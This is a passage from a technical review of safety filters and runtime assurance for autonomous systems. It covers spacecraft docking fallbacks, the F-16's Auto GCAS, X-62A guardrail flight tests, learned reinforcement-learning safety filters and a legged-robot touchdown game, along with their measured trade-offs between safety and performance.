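The switching filter with a simulated fallback also chattered. Dunlap and colleagues recommend barrier filters for real missions when the computer is fast enough, because they interfere less with the main controller. The comparison does not include docking times, so we can't tell from it how much time each filter adds to a mission.

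Dunlap and colleagues also describe what should happen if the filter is not enough. The spacecraft first moves to an orbit around its target where it can coast without using fuel, and stays there until a set condition is met or an operator has investigated. As a last resort, it turns its solar panels to the Sun and its antenna to the Earth. Each stage protects against a more serious fault than the last but interrupts the mission for longer. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025) reports that a US Air Force research team has since built general software for such filters.

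### The F-16's ground-collision system

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of a fighter jet that is about to hit the ground. Its main purpose is to save pilots who are disoriented or have passed out in a hard turn. Hobbs and colleagues describe a flight in May 2016 in which a student pilot lost consciousness and the F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

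Auto GCAS continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled level and pulled up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. It compares this path with a digital terrain map. If the path would come too close to the ground, the system flies the manoeuvre, and it returns control as soon as the aircraft is sure to clear the terrain.

Skoog, in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, lists the design rules in order of priority:

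1. Do no harm.
2. Do not impede the pilot.
3. Prevent collisions.

Hobbs and colleagues say that putting collision prevention last in this order was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot told researchers that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. If a very cautious version could prevent every ground collision, but one pilot in ten switched it off, it would prevent 90% of collisions. A less cautious version that every pilot left on could prevent more, for example 98%.

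**What counts as a needless activation?** The developers call an activation nuisance-free if it comes after an alert pilot would already have pulled up. To find that point, they used a 1995 study in which pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The developers measured how much longer each pilot could have waited before the recovery would have scraped the ground. From the results they set a limit of 1.5 seconds, and an activation is nuisance-free if less time than that remains.

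Skoog prefers to measure in time rather than distance because time accounts for speed and dive angle. An aircraft descending at 100 m/s falls 150 metres in 1.5 seconds, while one descending at 20 m/s falls 30 metres.

The 1.5-second limit also caps the safety margin, which must cover errors in the aircraft's position, the terrain map and the predicted manoeuvre. If it can't, the designers have to improve the data, accept needless activations or give up some protection. An alert pilot loses almost nothing to a system that stays within the limit, because they would have turned away first.

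Skoog's test plan began with at least 4 seconds to spare and reduced that margin to 3, 2 and then 1.5 seconds, stopping earlier if the crew became uncomfortable. It covered dives of up to 90 degrees and included separate flights to look for needless activations. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing* describes low flying among the peaks and canyons of the Sierra Nevada on the final flight.

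Air Combat Command reports 1,670 automatic recoveries in 103 test flights without a failure. If the recoveries were independent, that record would still be compatible with a failure rate of about one in 560.

The system has saved 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. The laboratory says that three quarters of F-16 fatalities happen when a working aircraft flies into the ground, and that the system can prevent 98% of these. These saves are good evidence of the system's benefit, but they do not show how often it interrupted pilots needlessly.

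**Which protection did the designers give up?** Hobbs and colleagues describe several deliberate gaps:

- Pilots can choose a mode with smaller buffers for low flying, which reduces false alarms but also protects them less.
- The system does not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, or when the aircraft is flying too slowly or its nose is too high relative to the airflow.
- It does not activate if a subsystem that it relies on has failed.
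- Pilots can interrupt a recovery or turn the system off.

Auto GCAS is therefore not an absolute filter over the whole flight. For example, it does not protect a pilot who becomes disoriented on a landing approach.

Better engineering can reduce this conflict. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* reports that adjustments made after 2010, including changes to the path predictions and altitude buffers, extended the protection and reduced needless activations. More fallback manoeuvres can also help, because a system with several can wait to intervene until the last remaining one is about to become impossible. The F-16 system has only one, whereas a related system for avoiding other aircraft considers nine.

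*Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) proposes a barrier-based design to avoid premature activations, which it says disrupt pilots and reduce their trust. In 2026, Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reported that the US Navy was about to install Auto GCAS on its Super Hornet and Growler jets.

### Learned controllers and the X-62A

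The X-62A VISTA is a modified F-16 that an AI system can fly. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that one team trained a new type of neural network and had it flying the aircraft within six months, while earlier projects had taken years. *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, August 2026) reports that the aircraft used infrared sensor data to guide itself into position to intercept a real T-38 jet.

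The most detailed results for a safety filter on this aircraft come from flights with a human pilot. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a filter called Guardrails in September 2024. It blends the pilot's command with that of a fallback controller, which makes a level 180-degree turn:

applied command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × fallback's command,

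λ = e^(−βh) when h is positive, and 1 otherwise.

Here h is the smallest margin the aircraft would have if the fallback took over now, and β is a constant the designer chooses. If h is a distance in metres and β is 0.01, the fallback has 10% of the control at a margin of 230 metres, 50% at 69 metres and all of it at zero. The fallback starts taking control from the pilot well before the last safe moment, so Guardrails is not a perfect filter.

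In all 14 tests, the filter kept the aircraft within its altitude limits and out of forbidden airspace, even though the pilot often tried to break the limits. But the measured g-forces briefly exceeded their limit by a fraction of a g, because the filter's model of the aircraft was too simple. Singletary and colleagues say a larger margin or a better model would prevent this. A larger margin would also rule out some permitted manoeuvres.

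The altitude tests revealed two performance losses. Guardrails began to act relatively far above the altitude floor, and the aircraft bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against the limit. Giving the fallback more control near the limit would reduce the bobbing, but Singletary and colleagues chose to leave the pilot some authority there. A learned controller might not need that authority, but it might push against the limits more often than a pilot does. These flights can't show how much performance it would lose.

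Several layers of protection can also add up to a larger safety margin. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) examines an aircraft flown by a neural network under three monitors: a filter for collisions and forbidden airspace, a second system that checks values such as speed and angle of attack, and a human safety pilot. The filter has to act before either of the other two would step in. If the safety pilot takes control 3 seconds before a possible collision, a filter designed to wait until the last second will never act.

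### What do aviation standards require?

Aviation rules require an extremely low failure rate, which is slightly weaker than absolute safety. Hobbs and colleagues cite the commercial standard of "extremely improbable", or about one failure in a billion flight hours. Testing alone cannot establish such a rate, because 95% confidence would require about three billion hours without a failure.

Runtime assurance can avoid this problem because engineers can verify the monitor and fallback instead of the neural network. The industry standard ASTM F3269 covers aircraft that use runtime assurance to keep complex software within safe limits. The evidence must cover everything the guarantee relies on, including sensors and the timing of the switch. The simulated drone's 34 crashes came from a timing fault that a proof about the controllers alone would have missed. Hobbs and colleagues add that runtime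 assurance should increase confidence in a system, but the main controller still has to be reasonably safe on its own.

### Do these results apply to agents that keep learning?

The safety guarantee can still hold for an agent that keeps learning, provided the monitor accounts for every action the agent could take, as in SOTER. The performance figures apply less well, because an agent that is still exploring may trigger the fallback much more often than a finished controller, or may learn to avoid triggering it.

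Phan and colleagues' rover learned to avoid triggering the fallback. Whenever the fallback was in control, the system retrained the neural network, using a simulator to predict what the network's own actions would have led to. The researchers then tested each version of the network in the same 1,000 runs without a fallback, ending a run if the monitor would have intervened.

| Retraining updates | Monitor would have intervened | Ran out of time | Reached the target |
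|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 35 | 865 |
| 20,000 | 79 | 49 | 872 |
| 50,000 | 43 | 50 | 907 |
| 71,000 | 8 | 22 | 970 |

Retraining helped more than 3 million extra steps of ordinary training did, probably because it concentrated on situations where the network had failed. But the obstacles stayed in the same places, so the test does not show how the rover would cope with a changing environment.

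Phan and colleagues had similar success with a simulated insulin pump, whose fallback switched the pump off. They deliberately undertrained the controller, and the fallback took over in 250 of the first 400 runs but in none of the remaining 9,600.

How an agent is trained on takeovers also affects whether it keeps proposing unsafe actions. In Phan and colleagues' pendulum experiments, agents that trained on the fallback's actions, with no penalty for their own rejected ones, proposed an unsafe action in all 1,000 test runs, while agents penalised for rejected actions never did. In the power-grid study, the fallback's actions worked just as well as simulated ones for retraining, but the controller was also penalised for rejected actions and had already learned the task before retraining began.

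A delayed hand-back also makes learning harder. The perfect-filter theorem assumes that the filter's response depends only on the current state and the proposed action. With a delayed hand-back, an action that went through earlier may have no effect at the same position and speed because the fallback controller is still in charge. Unless the agent can observe which controller is in charge, it will get contradictory information about what its actions do.

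The 1.5-second rule for Auto GCAS works because alert pilots are uncomfortable near the ground and turn away before the system acts, so it does not transfer directly to learning agents either. A learning agent has no such habit unless its reward or training provides one, so it may fly up to the limit repeatedly. Every recovery would interrupt the task, even if the filter always waited until the last safe moment.

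## When do learned filters recover the lost performance?

A learned filter can recover performance lost to an overly cautious filter, but few experiments measure how much. The clearest figure comes from Zhang and colleagues' experiment with a point moving along a line, where a filter learned from data closed 94% of the gap in return between a crude filter and an exact one. Most other studies compare a learned filter with methods that have no filter, or report interventions instead of return. Neural networks make errors, so a learned filter is absolute only if something else checks its decisions.

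### Which parts of a filter can learning improve?

Learning can improve a filter's estimate of the safe set, its bound on disturbances and its fallback controller.

A better estimate of the safe set helps when the designer has no formula for it and has enforced a simple limit instead. Suppose the filter for the car from the first section caps its speed at 10 m/s everywhere. With 40 metres of clear road, the car could safely drive at 20 m/s, so the cap halves its speed there. A network that learns how the safe speed depends on the surroundings could remove this loss.

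A tighter disturbance bound shortens the distances the filter requires. If the designer knows only that the brakes deliver between 4 and 5 m/s², the car must keep 12.5 metres from the wall at 10 m/s. If a test stop then measures 4.9 m/s² with an error of at most 0.3, the brakes deliver at least 4.6 m/s², and 10.9 metres is enough. A sensor accurate to 0.1 would reduce the distance to 10.4 metres. Data can reduce only the uncertainty that comes from the designer's lack of knowledge. If the deceleration actually varies between 4 and 5 m/s² because grip differs from one stretch of road to the next, the filter still has to use 4.

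A better fallback controller lets the filter wait longer before overriding the agent. If a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a narrow obstacle, a fallback that can only brake at 5 m/s² needs 40 metres to stop. One that can swerve with the same sideways acceleration moves the car 2 metres to the side in 0.9 seconds, while it travels 18 metres forward. If there is room to swerve, the filter can leave the agent in control for another 22 metres.

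### How does a network learn a safety value?

Without disturbances, the reachability equation from the first section reads

V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) },

where V(x) is the smallest future margin from failure under the best possible actions and g(x) is the current margin. This form is awkward for training because it has many wrong solutions. If V were −100 everywhere and no real margin were that low, both sides would equal −100, and the network would call every state unsafe. A discount factor γ below 1 leaves only one solution:

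V(x) = (1 − γ) g(x) + γ min{ g(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) }.

Training repeats three steps. A simulator supplies a state, an action and the next state. The algorithm computes the right-hand side, using the network's current estimate for the next state. It then adjusts the network to move its output towards that result. When actions are continuous, a second network learns to pick the action with the highest value, and this network becomes the fallback controller. In adversarial training, a third network learns the most harmful disturbance.

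The discount also hides distant failures. Suppose the margin is 1 until an unavoidable crash and −1 from then on. A state n steps before the crash has the value 1 − 2γⁿ, which should be negative for every n. Instead, it becomes positive at n = 7 when γ = 0.9 and at n = 69 when γ = 0.99. Raising γ toward 1 reduces the error but slows learning.

Some methods learn a danger score instead of a margin. Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*, use the expected value of γᴺ, where N is the number of steps until the first violation. This score F satisfies

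F(x) = c(x) + (1 − c(x)) γ E[F(x′)],

where c(x) is 1 if state x breaks the rule and 0 otherwise, and x′ is the next state. With γ = 0.99, the score is 1 at a violation, 0.37 a hundred steps before it and 0 if no violation ever comes. Because a network's output is rarely exactly 0, they treat scores up to 0.1 as safe. With this γ, that would accept a state whose crash was certain but at least 230 steps away.

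### Why do safer agents make danger harder to learn?

A network learns where danger begins from examples of failure, and a safer agent produces fewer of them. Yang and colleagues call this the safety paradox. Let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of the number of steps until a violation, and let K be the number of simulated runs used to estimate the score. They proved that the expected relative error is at most

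|ln γ| σ / √K + (ln γ)² σ² / γ^μ.

With γ = 0.99 and K = 100, the upper bound on the error is 9% for an agent that fails after 50 ± 20 steps and 277% for one that fails after 200 ± 60 steps. The actual error may be far smaller. A second theorem shows that σ grows as a policy becomes safer, but only for states far from a violation where the agent still drifts towards danger at least half the time.

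One remedy is to train a second policy that deliberately breaks the rules while staying close to the agent's main policy. Once more than 95% of the visited states look safe, the second policy collects half of the training data. On 14 Safety Gymnasium tasks, this method had the fewest violations among nine algorithms. Its return was almost the same as that of a version without the second policy, so the better danger estimates improved safety with little effect on performance. The method used these estimates to guide the agent's learning, not to filter its actions, but a filter built on such estimates needs the same data. The method is meant for simulators, where deliberate violations do no damage.

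*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* describes a milder remedy, which is to store safe and unsafe experience separately and draw a fixed share of the training data from each. This keeps rare failures in the training data but cannot create new ones.

### The Q-learning filter and its threshold

Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, found a way around the problem of hidden distant failures. Their filter learns from a separate reward. Each safe step earns up to 1 point, with more for states farther from failure. Entering the failure set at time t costs

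1 / (γᵗ(1 − γ)).

With γ = 0.99, the penalty is 100 points at the start of an episode, 273 after 100 steps and about 15,200 after 500. Discounted back to the start, it is always worth 100 points, which is more than the agent can earn from any number of safe steps. States from which failure is unavoidable therefore have negative values, however far away the failure is. Because the penalty keeps growing, the method needs a maximum episode length.

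The filter passes an action if the action's learned value exceeds a threshold, and otherwise takes the action with the highest value. If the values were exact, a threshold of zero would keep the system safe. Because a real network's values are inexact, the designer raises the threshold until violations stop, and each increase makes the filter more restrictive.

The filter was tested on a simulated car that moved at 1.2 m/s and had to reach a corner of a square area. A forbidden circle with a radius of 1 metre blocked the direct route. The table shows averages over ten seeds, with 100 test episodes per seed.

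| Method | Return | Episodes without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| No safety measure | 46.4 | 1.7% |
| Risk-sensitive policy optimisation | 13.4 | 85.5% |
| Learned filter | 7.1 | 100% |
| Lagrangian method | 2.8 | 100% |
| Large fixed penalty | −2.1 | 100% |

The filter earned 4.2 points more than the Lagrangian method, and the spread between seeds suggests the difference is probably real. But the study includes no other filter, so it does not show that this one recovers return that another would lose. The 39-point gap to the unprotected agent also combines return lost by obeying the constraint with return lost to excess caution, because the unprotected agent almost always drove through forbidden ground. A thousand episodes without a violation are compatible with a true violation rate of about one in 330 episodes.

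A test on a real machine shows that an inaccurate model can make a learned filter conservative again. Sue and colleagues trained a filter to keep a soft silicone limb within 30° of vertical, using a simulator with a typical error of about 15°. To keep the real limb within that limit, they had to raise the filter's threshold to 90, which they describe as very conservative. They also warn that a filter that doesn't take the task into account can cause deadlocks when safety and the task conflict strongly.

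### Caution only where the network is uncertain

Raising a threshold makes a filter more cautious everywhere, including in states that are well represented in the network's training data. The older approach in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) has the same weakness. It trains a safety critic, a network that predicts the risk of failure, to overestimate the danger of the actions that the current policy prefers. This guards against underestimating risk, but can make hazardous actions hard to distinguish from merely unfamiliar ones.

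*Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2025) concentrates the overestimation of cost where the critic is uncertain. The method measures uncertainty by how much a training example would shift the critic's parameters. The penalty that pushes estimates upwards grows with this uncertainty, and doubles where the predicted cost is above average. For the most uncertain examples, the method also fills in costs from similar, less uncertain ones. When the agent proposes an action whose predicted cost is too high, the method compares the predicted costs of random variations and executes the one with the lowest.

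They compared it with a standard critic and a conservative critic on six simulated tasks. Each cell gives the average reward, followed by the average cost of violations per episode during training.

| Task | Standard critic | Conservative critic | Uncertainty-aware critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car to goal, 9 hazards | 6.60 / 1.02 | 6.56 / 1.03 | 6.55 / 0.96 |
| Car to goal, 20 hazards | 7.54 / 5.65 | 8.65 / 5.28 | 8.84 / 5.05 |
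| Car to button, 8 hazards | 5.12 / 5.96 | 5.48 / 5.57 | 6.38 / 6.02 |
| Car to button, 14 hazards | 2.48 / 4.04 | 6.45 / 6.49 | 7.69 / 6.32 |
| Robot arm reaching | 1.98 / 3.18 | −1.53 / 3.91 | 3.92 / 3.20 |
| Running with a speed limit | 3.19 / 0.32 | 4.13 / 2.71 | 3.76 / 0.20 |

The new critic regained 16% and 19% of reward on the button tasks and 2% on the harder goal task, compared with the conservative critic. It regained nothing on the easier goal task and earned less on the running task. Each method had five runs, and every gain was smaller than the conservative critic's margin of error. The paper's headline figure, a cut in violations of about 40%, is relative to an agent with no protection. The new critic's cost was 8% higher than the conservative critic's on the easier button task.

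After training, the agents differed more clearly in task success. Over ten test runs, the agent with the new critic completed both button tasks every time, while the agent with the conservative critic completed the easier one in 70% of runs and the harder one in 80%. But on the easier task, the new critic's agent had an average cost of 15.9, about twice the conservative agent's 7.9 and three times the budget of 5. Bethell and colleagues aim to limit average cost, so their results are weak evidence of how much performance an absolute filter could regain.

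### Expanding the safe set with a learned model

A filter can also grow less cautious while the agent works. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) combines a learned filter with a learned model of the system's motion. The model consists of seven networks trained on the same data. Their predictions agree only where the data are plentiful, and the method treats large disagreement as a failure, just like a fall or a collision.

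The method then repeats a loop:

1. It trains the model on all data collected so far.
2. It trains a filter inside the model to avoid both failures and uncertain regions.
3. It trains the agent under this filter, partly in the model and partly in the real environment.
4. It adds the new data to the collection and starts again.

Each round can enlarge the region where the model's uncertainty is low, which allows a more permissive filter in the next round. The loop resembles the feasible-zone method described earlier, but it relies on agreement among the networks instead of a proven limit on how fast the dynamics can change.

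The filter network sets a boundary between allowed and forbidden actions. For a cart pushed with a force between −1 and 1, an output of 0.25 allows everything from −0.5 to 1, and an output of 0.75 allows only 0.5 to 1. In general, an output vector u allows the actions a with

w · a ≥ (2‖u‖ − 1)‖w‖₁, where w = u/‖u‖.

Here ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of w's components. A longer u forbids more actions, so the training subtracts a penalty proportional to its length. When the researchers removed this penalty, the filter remained safe on the cart task but the agent's return fell, which is direct evidence that needless restriction reduces performance.

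The experiments tested the method on two simulated systems with ten seeds each. In one, a cart had to carry an upright pole to a point near the end of its track. In the other, a two-legged walker had to keep its body within set limits on height and tilt. The comparison included PPO with a Lagrangian penalty, an earlier learned filter called DH-RL, and an agent with no safety measure.

On the cart task, the new method earned the highest return of the three safe methods. Its return rose gradually as the certain region spread towards the goal, and no seed had more than one failure. On the walker, it matched the Lagrangian method, but its return stopped improving, apparently because the certain region grew too slowly in 17 dimensions. On both tasks, it had at least a hundred times fewer total failures than any other method. The unprotected agent still earned more throughout. Eisele and colleagues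 plot the returns without tabulating them, so the curves show the direction of the change from DH-RL but not its exact size.

The failure counts exclude the data collected to train the first model, which took 30,000 steps on the cart and 4 million on the walker, all without any safety constraint. Someone with a real walking robot would need a safe source for those 4 million steps. The filter was also more cautious than necessary. In checks on the cart, every prediction in the certain region was accurate, but so were many outside it, and the filter still kept the agent away from those states.

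### A learned filter against a model-based one

*Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Lu and colleagues, May 2026) directly compares a learned filter with a conventional predictive one. The learned filter keeps the mathematical form of a predictive filter, which picks the action closest to the proposed one subject to linear constraints. It learns the constraints by trial and error, with penalties for violations and for large corrections, instead of deriving them from a model. It runs only about ten steps of the optimisation.

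The table shows results for a cart balancing a pole, where noise of increasing strength disturbed the controller's proposals. Each cell gives the share of steps that broke a limit, followed by the sum of squared corrections per run.

| Task and noise level | Model-based predictive filter | Ordinary neural network | Learned predictive filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing, 5 | 0% / 175 | 7.4% / 258 | 0% / 164 |
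| Balancing, 8 | no solution | 9.6% / 407 | 0% / 403 |
| Following a path, 5 | 68.1% / 693 | 0% / 1,220 | 0% / 189 |
| Following a path, 8 | no solution | 0.7% / 2,001 | 0% / 767 |

The learned filter was safer here, usually made much smaller corrections, and needed about 36 times less computation per step than the model-based filter. But the model-based filter used a simplified, linear model of a nonlinear system. On a system of four connected water tanks with linear dynamics, neither filter allowed a violation, and the learned one made larger corrections. At a noise level of 1, its squared corrections summed to 15.5, compared with 4.0 for the model-based filter. Learning therefore seems to have helped by making up for a poor model. Yin and colleagues report no returns, and the drone experiments described earlier showed that smaller corrections do not always mean better task performance.

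### The touchdown game

The largest recent test of an agent trained under a learned filter is a robot game in *Turning Safety into Competence*, from September 2026. Two four-legged Unitree Go2 robots start at opposite ends of a 5.2 by 3 metre field, and each tries to reach the other's end first. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. If they collide, the robot that was closing in faster counts as causing it.

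The researchers first trained the filter, without reference to winning. One network learned to keep the robot safe, another learned to drive it towards failure, and a critic learned to estimate how dangerous each action is. The robot has 12 leg joints and the networks receive 62 measurements, far too many to calculate the safe set exactly. When the robot is running, the filter searches the actions the critic accepts for the one closest to the proposed action. If it finds none, the safety network takes over.

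They then trained the playing policies with the filter on, in 8,192 simulated games at once. About a third of the opponents were earlier versions of the policies. The agents received no penalty when the filter intervened.

#### What does the theorem guarantee?

A policy in a competitive game can do well on average and still have a weakness that an opponent can target. Its exploitability is the gap between the result that perfect play guarantees and the result it gets against the opponent that does best against it. In a symmetric game, perfect play guarantees an even score, so if that opponent wins 55% of games and loses 44%, the policy's exploitability is 0.11.

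The paper extends the perfect-filter theorem to two players. If both play through perfect filters and reach an equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing policy, then their filtered behaviour is also an equilibrium of the original game, provided that both players use only safe policies. To see why, suppose a player could gain in the original game by switching to another safe policy. A perfect filter would pass that policy's actions unchanged, so the player could also gain by switching in the filtered game, which contradicts the equilibrium.

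The theorem's condition applies to both players, so the theorem does not rule out that a reckless opponent could succeed by charging at a robot whose filter always makes it give way. The theorem also assumes perfect filters, and the researchers leave open how much exploitability an imperfect one adds.

#### Results in simulation

The eight baselines were four training methods, each tested with and without the same filter added afterwards. The methods were ending the game on a violation, penalising violations, CPO, and PPO with a Lagrangian penalty. Each method used five seeds, and each pairing played 3,900 games. The researchers also ran a version in which one robot attacked and the other defended.

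| Method | Wins, symmetric game | Games without a violation | Wins, attack and defence | Games without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with the filter | 76.5% | 90.0% | 77.5% | 87.9% |
| Early ending | 56.0% | 84.2% | 68.1% | 69.7% |
| Early ending, filter added | 51.3% | 87.6% | 46.0% | 69.1% |
| Penalty | 52.8% | 75.9% | 51.4% | 68.9% |
| Penalty, filter added | 53.5% | 89.2% | 41.6% | 76.6% |
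| CPO | 37.6% | 65.3% | 22.3% | 46.9% |
| CPO, filter added | 40.5% | 84.3% | 30.6% | 71.4% |
| Lagrangian | 37.2% | 69.1% | 63.0% | 67.6% |
| Lagrangian, filter added | 44.6% | 91.5% | 49.5% | 75.7% |

In the symmetric game, the policy trained with the filter had a win rate 23 percentage points higher than the best policy that got the same filter later. In the attack and defence game, the gap was 28 points. Because the filter was identical, most of the gap probably arose because the other policies hadn't adapted to it. Adding the filter late lowered the early-ending policy's win rate by 22 points in the attack and defence game.

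Exploitability differed even more. The strongest opponent in the pool had a net win rate of 0.11 against the policy trained with the filter, and between 0.54 and 0.75 against the baselines. The pool included unfiltered opponents that often broke the rules, so the policy remained hard to exploit somewhat beyond the theorem's condition. But a pool of nine methods may not contain the opponent that would best exploit the policy, so an opponent trained specifically to beat it would be a harder test.

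All the filtered policies used the same filter, so the study does not show that a learned filter beats an older kind. The game also suits filters well because breaking a rule means losing. Avoiding violations therefore mostly helps the agent earn reward, and the constraint reduces performance only slightly. The filter was also far from absolute, since one symmetric game in ten still included a violation.

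#### Tests against a human

Real robots also played against a person, ten rounds per role for each method. The robot succeeded as attacker if it reached the line, and as defender if it held out until time ran out.

| Method | Attack: success | Attack: safe | Defence: success | Defence: safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with the filter | 70% | 80% | 70% | 90% |
| Early ending | 50% | 60% | 60% | 80% |
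| Penalty | 30% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| CPO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Lagrangian | 20% | 20% | 10% | 60% |

The filter-trained robot succeeded in 14 of 20 rounds, compared with 11 for early ending and 3 for the Lagrangian method. Its lead over early ending could easily be chance, but its lead over the Lagrangian method is unlikely to be. The human moved fastest against the filter-trained robot, at an average peak of 2.14 m/s when defending and 2.40 m/s when attacking, so that robot probably faced the hardest opposition. CPO's perfect safety record in defence is another case of safety without usefulness, since its robot only wandered across the field and never stopped the human.

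### How can engineers check a learned filter?

A learned filter gives up certainty because its network may classify an unsafe action as safe. This error is most likely in situations missing from its training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters* (2025) warns that filters working from camera images can make high-confidence errors about unfamiliar hazards and can even miss familiar ones. Engineers have three main ways to catch such errors.

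The filter can simulate each proposed action followed by the learned fallback controller, as the rollout-based filter did in the Safety Gymnasium experiment. The guarantee then depends on the simulator instead of the network, so the simulator must be accurate or include every possible disturbance.

**Formal verification.** An engineer can try to prove that the trained filter is safe in every state. Yin and colleagues derive such a test for systems with linear dynamics, where the next state is Ax + Bu and the safe set consists of the states with Gx ≤ c. The test looks for the worst case,

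max over x, û and i of Gᵢ(Ax + Bu) − cᵢ,

where x is any state in the safe set, û is any proposal, u is the filter's answer to it and i runs over the individual limits. If the worst case is zero or less, no single step can leave the set, and by induction the system stays inside for good. The exact search is hard, so they suggest solving an easier problem whose answer is at least as pessimistic. If that answer is safe, the filter is too. If not, the test is inconclusive.

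The filter learns without a model, but the test's proof needs the exact A and B. It also assumes that the filter solves its optimisation fully instead of stopping after ten steps. The paper reports no completed proof for any of its filters. The test does not apply to the nonlinear cart and pole, where the learned filter had its clearest advantage.

**Statistical bounds.** Conformal prediction uses past errors to set a margin for the next one. If an engineer records 999 errors and sets the margin at the 990th smallest, a new error from the same conditions has at least a 99% chance of staying within it. The method assumes nothing about the shape of the error distribution. But at 99% per step, a run of 1,000 steps would contain about ten errors outside the margin on average, so the filter is not absolute.

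*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters* uses conformal prediction to set the level of uncertainty above which a situation counts as unfamiliar. Its filter then steers the robot away from unfamiliar situations as well as known failures. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* continually adjusts the rule for switching to the fallback, based on observed errors in the filter's predictions. This helps when conditions drift, but the filter has to make some errors before it can correct for them.

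### Conditions for recovering performance

A learned filter can recover only the performance lost to the old filter's excess caution. If a speed limit itself causes the loss, no filter that enforces the limit can recover it. Excess caution is likely if the old filter used a crude safe set, a poor model or a weak fallback. With the moving point, the old filter was crude, and the learned one recovered nearly all the lost performance. On the water tanks, the conventional filter already had a good model, and the learned one only interfered more.

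The training data must also cover both sides of the boundary between safe and unsafe states. Without examples of failure, the network cannot locate the boundary reliably. The designer must then either accept violations or raise the threshold, which restores the caution that learning was supposed to remove. Data from deep inside the safe set add little, because the old filter already allowed those states.

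The agent also has to train under the filter it will use. Suppose a car has learned to stop 2.5 metres farther from the wall than necessary because its old filter required it. If engineers install a more permissive filter, the car will keep stopping in the same place because it never proposes the newly allowed actions. Its return stays the same until it explores again. A policy that has never trained under the new filter may even do worse with it, as the early-ending policy did in both versions of the touchdown game.

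Finally, the conditions of use must match those in which the filter learned. With the soft limb, differences between the simulator and the machine forced the designers to give up much of the freedom the filter might have allowed. A new load, a worn joint or a different floor can cause the same kind of mismatch later. A filter that detects unfamiliar conditions can return to a wide margin, but the agent then keeps the regained performance only where the filter has enough data.
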